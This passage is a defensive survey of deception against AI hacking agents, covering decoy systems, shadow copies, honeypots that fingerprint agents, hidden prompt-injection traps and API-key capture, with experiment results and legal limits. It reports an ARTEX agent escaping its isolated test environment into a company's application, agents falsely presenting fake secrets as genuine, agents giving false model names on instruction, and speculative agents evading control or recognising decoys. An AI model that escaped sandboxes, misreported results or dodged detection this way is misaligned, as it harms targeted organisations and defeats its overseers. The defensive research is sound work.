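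The main drawback is that the planted text can also halt the defender's own agents. Tracebit suggests using triggers aimed at models the defender doesn't use, but this leaves the defender exposed to attackers who use the same model as its own staff. Tracebit also notes that an agent fixing a fault normally reads only the secret it needs, though this offers less protection for an agent whose job is to audit every secret. An agent that investigates break-ins could also halt if a log contains a copy of the text.

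### A false report that needs no safety mechanism

Another commenter on Schneier's post suggests that models without guardrails might be even easier to manipulate by other means. Tracebit's October experiment partly supports the broader idea that a defender can stop an agent without triggering a refusal. Among other traps, Tracebit planted a fake report of an earlier security test, which labelled the account's real weak points as decoys. The report contained no instructions to the agent and nothing that a safety filter would block.

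For four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), the number of runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 with the report alone. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, without trying flaws they could have exploited. The baseline already had ordinary decoys, so the added text caused the drop in this case.

Tracebit highlights these four of the seven models it tested, and they appear to be the easiest to deceive. When it combined the fake report with eight other traps, the four never reached an objective, but GPT-6 Astra did in 8 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 and GLM in 2. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. An agent can test the fake report's claims by trying one of the supposed decoys, although a cautious attacker may not want to risk setting off an alarm.

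## Decoy systems that keep an attacking agent busy

A fake security report can persuade an agent to give up, but it doesn't stop an agent that tests the report's claims and carries on. A decoy system can keep such an agent busy by answering its commands, offering it files and passwords, and leading it from one fake discovery to the next. Two research groups tested such systems on real flaws in web applications. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates the decoy during the attack and leaves the real application within reach. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys planned in advance and moves an attacker who touches one to a copy of the application.

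### Why agents drop fixed lures

Before building anything, Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested how well ordinary lures hold an agent's attention. They adapted 13 lures from the studies by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues and by Pasquini and colleagues, placed them in page comments and other text that an agent's tools would pick up, and let agents attack the applications. The researchers could not trace any action to eight of the lures. Each of the other five led the agent to take one or two actions before it returned to the real flaw.

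Judging by the agents' logs, the agent ignored six lures because they didn't fit what it was trying at the time. Five others were easy to disprove. One comment, for example, mentioned an account with a weak password, but the agent checked the machine's list of users, found no such account and moved on. In the remaining two cases, the agent already had a working attack on the real application and no reason to leave it. Even when an agent followed a lure, it soon ran out of things to find, because nobody had built anything behind it.

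A conventional attack script may keep attacking a decoy once it has selected one. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent can instead treat signs of deception as a reason to stop working on that machine.

The security firm Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Opening a fake file once is enough to raise an alarm, but keeping an agent away from the real application requires it to stay with the decoy.

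The test of fixed lures also tested Mantis under harder conditions than it was designed for, because the agent saw the planted text at the start, before it had broken into a decoy.

### How AgentSnare invents a server

AgentSnare lures attacking agents in with a fake maintenance login. A small program in front of the application passes traffic through and adds pointers to this login in places that testers routinely inspect, such as page comments and the file that tells search engines which pages to skip. The login needs no password and opens a command line on what looks like a server. The real application stays vulnerable, and the agent can return to it at any time.

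Most of the server doesn't exist yet. Suppose the agent asks to read a configuration file that AgentSnare hasn't created. The system then works as follows:

1. It consults a record of established facts, which covers the files, accounts and services the agent has already seen and any changes the agent has made.
2. It works out which new leads this file could plausibly contain. A configuration file may reveal a database password, but not a way into some unrelated machine.
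3. A small language model writes the file and lists the facts it implies, for instance that a database exists at a certain address and accepts a certain account.
4. A conventional program checks the proposal. If the proposal passes, the program adds the facts to the record and shows the agent the file.

The checks require the text to suit the agent's command and have the right format. The new facts must agree with the record, follow from a lead the agent has found, and stay the same if the agent asks again. The file must also respect the system's permissions and reveal no real secrets. If a proposal fails a check, the agent sees an ordinary failure and the record doesn't change.

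Once the file exists, the conventional program handles further commands on it without the language model. If the agent deletes the file, it stays deleted, and if the agent looks for the database, it finds one that matches the file. The decoy therefore fits the agent's current idea, remains consistent when the agent checks it, and always offers a next step. Mantis's tarpit was also endless, but it offered only more folders.

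The small model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that the researchers trained to choose discoveries an attacker will pursue. To create the training examples, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash play the defender and propose three versions of each new item, then play the attacker and produce four possible next moves for each version. They kept the version after which the simulated attacker most often continued exploring the decoy, and trained Qwen on 24,807 of these choices. None of the examples came from the benchmark they later used.

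### Delay, Divert and Defuse

A count of break-ins doesn't show what an agent did with its time, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues added three measures. Suppose an agent makes *T* tool calls in a run, and *D* of them go to the decoy. It first enters the decoy at call number *τ*, and *R* of the calls after that go to the decoy. It makes *C* valid claims to have completed its task, of which *F* rest on evidence from the decoy. Then

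Delay = *D* / *T*

Divert = *R* / (*T* − *τ*)

Defuse = *F* / *C*

If an agent makes 100 calls, enters the decoy at call 20 and sends 48 of the remaining 80 calls there, Delay is 49 per cent and Divert is 60 per cent. If nine of the agent's ten claims of success rest on fake files, Defuse is 90 per cent.

Delay depends on both how soon the agent finds the decoy and how long it stays there, while Divert covers only what happens after the agent enters. Neither measures time, since one call may take a second and another several minutes. Defuse measures how often the agent would give its operator a false result.

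### Fifteen applications and four models

The researchers randomly chose 15 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a benchmark that reproduces critical flaws found in real web applications and automatically checks whether an agent has exploited them. They ran PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, allowing 200 tool calls per run. Each model attacked each application three times under each defence. A model-application pair counted as exploited if any of the three runs succeeded.

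AgentSnare's competitors included Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, both of which had the same entry lure as AgentSnare. Cowrie is a widely used honeypot with a prepared file system and scripted replies. HoneyLLMd uses GPT-5.4-mini to write replies that fit the stage of the attack.

| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Exploited pairs, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 |
| 13 fixed lures | – | – | – | 29 |
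| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 |

Most of the evidence comes from two models. Without a defence, Opus 4.6 exploited 13 applications and GLM-5.3 exploited 11, while GPT-5.4 exploited three and MiniMax M3 two. MiniMax exploited three with HoneyLLMd in place, one more than without a defence, which suggests how much luck affects such small counts. The drop to zero with AgentSnare is too large to be luck. Still, if the 29 exploitable pairs of model and application were independent, the true share of pairs that AgentSnare fails to protect could be about 10 per cent.

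The agents kept sending some calls to the real application, which still had its flaw. They may have failed because the decoy used up too much of their 200-call allowance, or because its fake evidence drew them away from promising leads. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If the allowance was the main constraint, an attacker willing to pay for 1,000 calls might still get in.

A fixed decoy can still help. Cowrie's file system is fixed, yet Cowrie reduced the number of exploited pairs from 29 to 19. An agent can log in to Cowrie, run commands and look around, which takes longer than dismissing a comment on a web page. Part of AgentSnare's advantage over the 13 lures therefore comes from giving the agent a place to explore, whether or not that place adapts.

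### The parts of AgentSnare and their cost

To see which parts of the defence matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and attacked the same 15 applications with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. This model exploited six of the applications when they had no defence.

| Model that writes the decoy | Record and consistency checks | Exploited applications, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0 |
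| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 1 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | Yes | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 4 |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training and the record-keeping system are both essential for reliable protection. The order of the results supports this conclusion, but with only 15 applications, a difference of three or four could be due to chance. The four versions also absorbed similar shares of the agent's calls, with Delay varying by less than six percentage points. Most of the diversion must therefore come from something they share, probably the entry lure and a language model that responds to any request the agent makes. The record may matter more for the agents that check what they find.

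AgentSnare's model is small enough to run on one graphics card, using about 8 gigabytes of memory. The typical reply takes about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers connected at once. Trapping an agent on one task takes about 134,000 tokens. A defender using a commercial model instead would pay $0.31 to $3.61 per session, depending on the model.

The defender's cost matters because an attacker can start many agents cheaply. A defender using a commercial model would spend between $35 and $485 an hour to handle 32 simultaneous sessions. Running the model locally has no charge per token, so the paper lists its cost as zero, but the defender still has to buy and power the graphics card.

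### An attacker that expects decoys

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an attacking agent that looks for signs of a honeypot and changes its plan when it finds them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran this agent with GPT-5.4 against AgentSnare.

| GPT-5.4 as the attacker | Delay | Divert | Defuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent (PentestGPT) | 37.7% | 45.0% | 96.5% |
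| Decoy-aware agent (Rouxii) | 39.6% | 50.2% | 77.6% |

Rouxii spent at least as much of its effort on the decoy as the ordinary agent did, though it was more careful about what it claimed as proof. It exploited none of the 15 applications when AgentSnare protected them, one when HoneyLLMd did, and three when they were unprotected. Because it could exploit only three without any protection, the result is weak evidence that AgentSnare stops a strong attacker that expects deception.

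Rouxii also works best when its prompt lists specific clues. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that Rouxii identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases with such a prompt, but in only 19 per cent without it. AgentSnare was new, so Rouxii presumably had no clues specific to it. A tougher test would use an attacker who had studied how AgentSnare behaves.

### ARTEX in real intrusions

Roh and colleagues used ARTEX as the attacker, a tool that criminals and state-backed groups already use. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it on July 26, 2026, for authorised security testing. ARTEX is a harness with no model of its own. The operator names a target, and a model breaks the job into goals whose completion the system can verify. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, "planner" and "worker" agents then carry out the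 attack, and a reporter agent writes up the results.

Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. On October 7, the security firm CrowdStrike reported its use against a South Korean finance company. Autumn-27 denied any involvement and took the code offline the next day, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*. By then, other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

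Some of the later campaigns were large. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. Help Net Security writes that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer organisations, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says that the compromise gave access to that many. Another Chinese group, which CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of them.

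People still direct these campaigns. VAPOR PANDA's operator gave the agents instructions in Mandarin, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The biggest change is speed. In one case Microsoft reported, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. A researcher was running ARTEX on a security benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS.

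The AI framework ARTEX does little to hide its activity, which should help defenders who use decoys. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed that such frameworks interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The NCSC recommends placing honeytokens and tripwires where no legitimate user would go, partly to use up the agent's time, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports similar advice from Ireland's cyber security centre. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

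### A copy of the application for confirmed attackers

AgentSnare protects an application only as long as the agent prefers the decoy. Roh and colleagues instead cut off the attacker's access to the real application. As early as 2005, researchers proposed sending suspicious visitors to an instrumented copy of the application. The newer elements are that the attackers are agents and that a language model plans the decoys from the application's source code.

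Claude Opus 4.8 does the planning before any attack, in two roles. An analyst reads the code and configuration, sends requests to a test copy, and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. The analyst isn't told which flaw the application has. A designer turns this list into fake pages, fake service addresses, hints that point to them, and honeytokens. Automatic checks reject the plan if, for example, a decoy's address already exists on the real application.

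During an attack, a conventional program called a router classifies each visitor as normal, suspect or a confirmed attacker. Normal visitors reach the real application. Visitors become suspect if their requests resemble a known type of attack or produce a burst of errors, but the router still lets those requests through. It confirms a visitor as an attacker when they use a honeytoken, open a decoy or attack one of the places on the analyst's list. From that request onward, the router sends everything new from that visitor to the shadow copy.

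The shadow copy is a working clone of the application, including the flaw, with its own network, storage and fake secret. Deceptive replies arrive two to four seconds late, which also makes the system a mild tarpit. A confirmed visitor never returns to the real application.

Roh and colleagues first used Opus 4.8 to attack all 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench. They then ran ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same tasks and on 20 new ones they had not used in the design. This model was a realistic choice because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX servers. The researchers also tried an enhanced version, in which Opus 4.8 adds new decoys to the shadow copy during the attack and the router has extra rules for confirming an attacker.

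| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | With the fixed plan | With the enhanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The zero for the fixed plan against ARTEX on CVE-Bench comes from 31 valid runs. The researchers discarded other runs, mostly because ARTEX had used a prohibited web tool. The new tasks give cleaner evidence because all 20 runs were valid and nobody had adjusted the decoys for those tasks.

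The figures for Opus 4.8 come from the tasks on which the researchers developed the defence, and the designer's instructions included observations of how Opus 4.8 had behaved on them. These conditions favoured the defence, but Opus 4.8 still achieved five compromises, which suggests that a strong agent can get through. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, so they weren't entirely unprepared for decoys.

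### Exploits moved to the shadow copy

In the ARTEX tests, the researchers ran the benchmark's grader on both the shadow copy and the real application. With the fixed plan, ARTEX's exploits worked on the shadow copy in 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. In those runs ARTEX still found and exploited a flaw, but on a machine with nothing of value on it. The researchers have no such record for Opus 4.8, so the reason for its lower success is unclear.

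ARTEX exploited 15 of the new tasks when nothing protected them and 12 on the shadow copy. The gap could be chance, or the decoys could have distracted ARTEX from three flaws it would otherwise have exploited. Roh and colleagues can't tell which, because they kept only one run per task for each version of the defence. The runs with decoys also had 25 per cent more time, though the slow replies partly offset this.

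Moving an attacking agent to a shadow copy may work better than blocking it, because a blocked agent gets an error and may try another route, while an agent on the copy may stop because it thinks it has succeeded. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against the two versions of the defence. In 20 of those 30 runs it had no working exploit, so the lure alone produced the false result. In five of the reports, ARTEX identified another item as a decoy but still presented the fake secret as genuine. According to Check Point research described in Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, ARTEX also claims successes it hasn't achieved in real campaigns, so its mistakes here may not be typical of other agents. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

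The experiment doesn't show that moving attackers to a decoy protects an application better than blocking them, because the researchers didn't test a router that returned errors to every confirmed attacker. Such a router might have kept the real application just as safe. According to *Optional Traps* (2026), few studies in this field compare deception with an equally hardened system that has no decoys.

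### Attacks that come before confirmation

Until the router confirms an attacker, the real application receives every request. In the ARTEX tests of the fixed plan, the router typically needed five or six requests and less than half a minute to confirm the attacker. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, attack requests reached the real application before the router confirmed the attacker, seven in one run and four in the other, but none of them worked. Opus 4.8's five successes must have come from requests that reached the real application before the router switched the model to the copy.

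The margin depends partly on the analyst, which named the vulnerable part of the code in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. The analyst had missed the flaw in six of the 15 valid runs on applications that ARTEX could exploit when they were undefended. The router still caught ARTEX each time, because ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another place on the list. In one of these runs, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests before it opened a decoy, but they happened to go to an address that didn't exist. An agent that probed less and went straight to the flaw might have succeeded.

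In the tests, the router could also always identify the attacker's requests, because each attacker had its own entrance to the application. A public website can't arrange that. Its router would have to recognise visitors by network address or login session, and an attacker who changed either would be treated as a normal visitor again. Microsoft told Help Net Security that ARTEX's operators already vary their network addresses. In another campaign, the attackers' software changed addresses without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). An attacker who took a new address every four requests could send many requests to the real application before the router caught up. Honeytokens would help somewhat, since using a fake password reveals the attacker at any address.

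A router can also mistake a customer for an attacker. In 117 runs, it never made this mistake with a harmless program that followed links around the site, but that program didn't log in, search or upload files. Once the router confirms a visitor as an attacker, it never reverses that decision, so a misidentified customer might place orders on the shadow copy, and the business would never receive them.

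ARTEX also kept a database of notes from one task to the next, and in 22 runs it saw notes from an earlier attack on the same flaw. The fall in real compromises remained statistically significant when the researchers excluded the affected tasks.

### When a fixed decoy is enough

Fixed lures made no difference in the AgentSnare study, but a fixed plan prevented nearly all real compromises in the Gingerbread House study. These results are compatible because the decoys served different purposes. When the real application stays accessible, a decoy has to keep the agent occupied for the whole attack, which a planted comment can't do. When there is a router, the agent only has to touch a decoy once.

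The router often confirmed the attacker without needing a decoy. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the fixed plan, it did so because of an attack on one of the places the analyst had listed. Much of the protection therefore came from predicting where an attacker would strike and recognising the attempt, which web firewalls already do with more general rules.

Adding decoys during the attack brought no clear benefit once the router was in place. The enhanced version reduced Opus 4.8's compromises from five to one, but that difference could be chance. If it isn't, the extra router rules are more likely to be the cause than the new decoys, because the model that invents decoys starts only after confirmation, when the attacker can no longer send new requests to the real application. New decoys might still make the deception more convincing. In 51 pairs of runs, ARTEX reported a fake secret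 as genuine in 10 runs with the fixed plan and 17 with the enhanced version, though this difference could also be chance.

A third experiment supports using adaptive decoys where the real application stays open, but the effect was much smaller. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put a decoy next to a web service with a real database flaw. They tested eight attacking agents with two models each, running each combination three times. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without a defence, 44 with a fixed decoy and 38 with a decoy that adapted to their behaviour. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for five of the eight successful attacks that the adaptive decoy prevented. The real flaw was evidently easy to exploit, and an agent that quickly finds a working attack has little reason to explore anything else.

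No experiment has compared AgentSnare with a router and a shadow copy. On present evidence, the router offers stronger protection where the defender can reliably identify visitors, because it doesn't depend on what the agent finds interesting. Planning cost only about $2 per application in the tests, but the router also requires the application's source code, which a company that rents its software may not have, and a second running copy. AgentSnare needs neither, so it suits more applications, but the agent can leave the decoy at any time.

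## Traps that identify an agent or strike back at its operator

A decoy that keeps an attacking agent busy also records everything the agent sends it. A defender may be able to work out from that record whether the visitor is an agent, and which model and harness it uses. Some traps are also designed to obtain the attacker's secrets or run code on the attacker's machine, which raises legal problems that ordinary decoys don't.

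### Telling agents from scripts and people

Most break-in attempts on the open internet come from simple scripts that try common passwords on one machine after another. In 2024 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, set out to find how many came from agents. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) adapted Cowrie, the honeypot with scripted replies that was also compared with AgentSnare. They ran it at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that suggested government or defence work, and made sure it appeared in the search engines hackers use to find targets.

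The honeypot's greeting, files and command output contained instructions for any language model to run a meaningless command or answer a simple general-knowledge question. An ordinary script can't follow these instructions, but a curious person can, so the honeypot also timed the replies. In Palisade's own tests, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read the text and type an answer. Most scripts were just as fast, so timing only helps tell agents from people. Palisade counted a visitor that followed the instructions as a potential agent, and as a confirmed agent if it also replied quickly.

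In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, lists seven potential agents and one confirmed agent. At least one of the eight was probably a person who played along, because the commands were often more than ten seconds apart.

Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16.6 million interactions with the honeypot by December 2025 and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, give the same agent counts for early 2026, when the total had passed 21 million attempts.

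Mittelsteadt and colleagues infer from the count that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force, but the count is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge. The honeypot imitates one kind of remote-login service, which mostly attracts attackers scanning for easy targets, and it detects only agents that respond to planted text. It would probably have missed most of the ARTEX campaigns later in 2026, which targeted specific organisations.

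### Making identification the price of entry

*Say Shibboleth*, whose authors include Reworr and the Mantis study's lead author, Pasquini, describes decoys that withhold something the agent wants until it has supplied useful evidence about itself. One decoy offers passwords and keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the agent has to name its model, which the decoy presents as a technical requirement. The agent then has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback plan. The decoy hands over the fake keys after accepting the last document. Real companies require such records, so the demand looks like normal paperwork.

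Agents readily named their models but often gave several names. In 32 per cent of runs, an agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers therefore listed the common false names and took the first plausible name that wasn't on the list. This rule identified the right model in 89 per cent of runs.

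If an agent gives no usable name, the system examines its writing. It breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and averages the results into a list of numbers, *f*. It has a similar average, *T*ₘ, for each known model *m*, and an average over all the known samples, *μ*. It then picks the model for which

cos(*f* − *μ*, *T*ₘ − *μ*)

is largest. This is the model whose writing differs from the average in the most similar way. The table shows how often each method identified the right model out of 15.

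| Decoy | Stated name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation keys | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change-approval desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login | 84% | – | – |

Random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time, so the writing contains useful clues. But most of the 90 per cent accuracy comes from agents giving their real names. The combined result changed by at most one percentage point when the researchers tested on a harness or a type of task they had left out of the training data.

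To identify the harness, the researchers built a decoy that poses as a system for updating a fleet of computers. Some harnesses hide part of any password before the model sees it, so how the password looks when the agent sends it back helps identify the harness. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply, so the decoy leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records what happens. Whether the harness runs several requests at once or one after another is another clue.

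This decoy identified the correct harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs. In about half of those runs, the answer depended on weaker clues that could have come from the model rather than the harness, such as a time limit the model set itself. Accuracy was highest for Anthropic's Claude Code, at 96 per cent, but that harness ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the decoy may partly have been detecting the model.

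### Agents with instructions to lie

An attacker who knows about these decoys can tell the agent to give a false name. The researchers tried this with six models on the change-approval desk, and the agents gave the false name in 92 per cent of runs. Identification by stated name fell from 95 to 8 per cent. Identification by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent, because the agents did not disguise how they wrote.

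The researchers suggest accepting a stated name only if the system already has writing samples from that model. This raised the combined accuracy from 8 to 79 per cent. But all three false names in the test were those of models the system had no samples from. An attacker could defeat the fix by using the name of a model the system knows. The defender would then have to rely on the writing alone, which did much worse in the main test than in this one. The attacker could also have another model rewrite everything the agent submits, which the researchers did not try.

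A trap is more likely to get an agent's real name by demanding it as part of the service than by planting an instruction to reveal it. In a comparison using five models, the demand produced the real name in 14 of 15 runs, and planted instructions produced it in none of 30. Every agent recognised the instruction as a prompt injection, and many concluded that the machine was a trap and told their operators. The agents still replied to the instruction 27 times, but with blank or made-up names. Planted text like Palisade's may therefore still show that a visitor is an agent, but it also warns the attacker.

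A small deployment of the new decoys on the internet has recorded real attacks. One came from DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had used neither the model nor the harness in their tests. They describe such findings as sparse and give no count.

### Hidden text in papers and contribution guides

Organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke a promise not to use language models. Most of these reviewers probably used a chatbot, not an agent, but the trap works the same way on both. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper's file telling any language model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

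There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use the right one by accident. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person checked every flagged review. The organisers found that 795 reviews by 506 people broke the rule, about 1 per cent of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of these reviewers.

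The true number of violations was probably higher. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the hidden text or rewriting the answer. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload a paper and paste in the answer.

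NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did something similar later in the year, but the trap misled at least one honest reviewer. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper to another format and saw the hidden text. He assumed the authors had planted it to get a favourable review, as some scientists have done, and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper. Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML check, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of machine-written reviews.

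Agents flood some open-source projects with contributions. In Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), the maintainer of a popular list of AI tools describes proposed changes rising from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more. He added a note to the contribution guide offering automated contributors faster approval if they put a certain mark in the proposal's title. *CONTRIBUTING.md에 Prompt Injection을 심었더니 PR의 50%가 봇이었다*, a Korean summary of the post, reports that 21 of the next 40 proposals carried the mark. The maintainer suspected that about eight of the others were also automated, which would bring the total to roughly 70 per cent.

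FeedBagel's *Open Source Maintainer Finds 40% of Pull Requests Are AI-Generated Bots* gives a different share, about 40 per cent, perhaps for a different period. StarryWorm (2026), who proposed a similar note for the game engine Godot, says that more than 400 contributions to the original project carried the identifying mark in the first month. StarryWorm's version openly asks agents to declare themselves and promises nothing in return. This helps to keep the count accurate, because people might also add the mark if it promised faster approval.

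A test on a personal website did much worse. For 11 days in April 2026, some pages contained invisible text telling visiting agents to contact a particular address and give their names. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports 48 outside requests to that address, none of which followed the instruction in full. About ten included the code that identified the planted text, and most of those came from the programs that OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu use to collect web pages. Those programs may only have been following an address they found in the page. An agent submitting code has good reason to read the contribution guide, because it is trying to get its work approved, but these visitors had nothing to gain by answering. The test ended when somebody reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a violation of its rules.

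### Decoys for agents outside human control

An agent that kept running outside anyone's control would need computing power, money and passwords. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose placing decoys near clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets to give early warning of such an agent. An AI company could also plant files that resemble its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and raise an alarm if an internal agent reads or moves them.

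Mittelsteadt and colleagues call this use speculative. The Hugging Face break-in gives it some support, because OpenAI's agents collected and tested other people's credentials without being told to.

A capable agent might recognise the decoys. Models learn about honeypots from their training data, which may come to include public discussion of these proposals. An agent that recognised a decoy could avoid it or feed it false information. The decoys would then catch mainly less capable agents, and a long period without detections could mean either that there were no agents to catch or that they had noticed the traps.

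Some decoys are harder to recognise than others. A fake password can look exactly like a real one, and an agent can't test it without setting off the alarm. An agent that avoids every suspicious password will also avoid some real ones. Defenders could also plant decoys of varying quality. If agents stopped visiting the crude ones but kept visiting the convincing ones, this might show that agents were becoming more capable. The first agents to operate without human control may be fairly unsophisticated, and catching one would be a useful warning.

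It is harder to tell whether an agent is acting on its own. An alarm looks the same whether the agent has escaped its developer or is working for a criminal, and knowing the model and harness doesn't show which is true. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest looking for pauses at important decisions, which might mean that a person is giving approval, but they describe the general problem as unsolved.

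### Capturing the attacker's key

AgentTrap, the adaptive decoy that sits next to a web service with a real flaw, is also designed to obtain the attacker's API key. The attacker's harness uses this secret key to access a model through its provider, which bills the account holder. The decoy gives limited replies at first, then shows stronger signs of a weakness as the agent keeps probing. It then claims that privileged access requires an API key. If the deception works, the agent finds the key on its own machine and sends it to the decoy.

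Wang and colleagues captured a key in nine of 48 runs. A simpler version, which always asked for the key after three interactions, succeeded in five.

| Attacking agents | Models | Keys captured by AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 5 of 6 |
| PentestAgent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 4 of 6 |
| Strix | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 0 of 6 |
| pentest-ai and PentAGI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 0 of 12 |
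| AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 18 |

All the captures came from CAI and PentestAgent, which gave up the key every time with the smaller Flash model and half the time with Pro. CAI instructs the model to check a target's replies for malicious content, but this didn't help when the request looked like one more step in the attack.

The agents running on Claude resisted because the model recognised an attempt to steal the key and refused to send it. Strix resisted because its tools run in a sandbox that can't reach the key, so the model could not have disclosed it even if the deception had worked. Wang and colleagues don't explain why pentest-ai and PentAGI never sent a key. They also never ran the same agent on both Claude and DeepSeek, so the table alone can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

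An attacker can easily copy Strix's protection by keeping the key away from the agent's tools. Recognising the trap also didn't stop the agents running on Claude, which still exploited the real flaw in 16 of 18 runs with AgentTrap in place, compared with 17 without it.

### Where the law draws the line

The main argument for striking back is speed. An agent can steal data within minutes, long before the police can act, and a defender who gains control of the attacker's machine could stop the theft and find out who is responsible. Mantis's counterattack mode gives a defender that control, and a newer system called BlackSea does something similar with booby-trapped files. *Say Shibboleth* describes both as "hack-back", the usual term for breaking into an attacker's systems in return.

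In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to deliberately damage a computer by sending it code. The Act exempts lawful work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exception for the victim of a break-in. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also bans unauthorised access and has no exception for victims. An attacker's machine is often in another country, whose laws may also apply.

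The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorised companies to use "defensive measures" on their own systems. It defined the term to exclude any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system whose owner hasn't agreed. Under these rules, recording what an agent does on a decoy is much less legally risky than taking over the machine it came from.

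Defenders have a weak argument if they say that the attacker's agent chose to download and run the file, because someone who opens a disguised virus sent by email also chooses to open it, and nobody treats that as consent. A captured API key is less clear-cut, since the agent sends it without running any of the defender's code on the attacker's machine. But using the key would mean entering the provider's service through someone else's account. Reporting the key to the provider would be much safer, since the provider can disable it and may know who holds the account.

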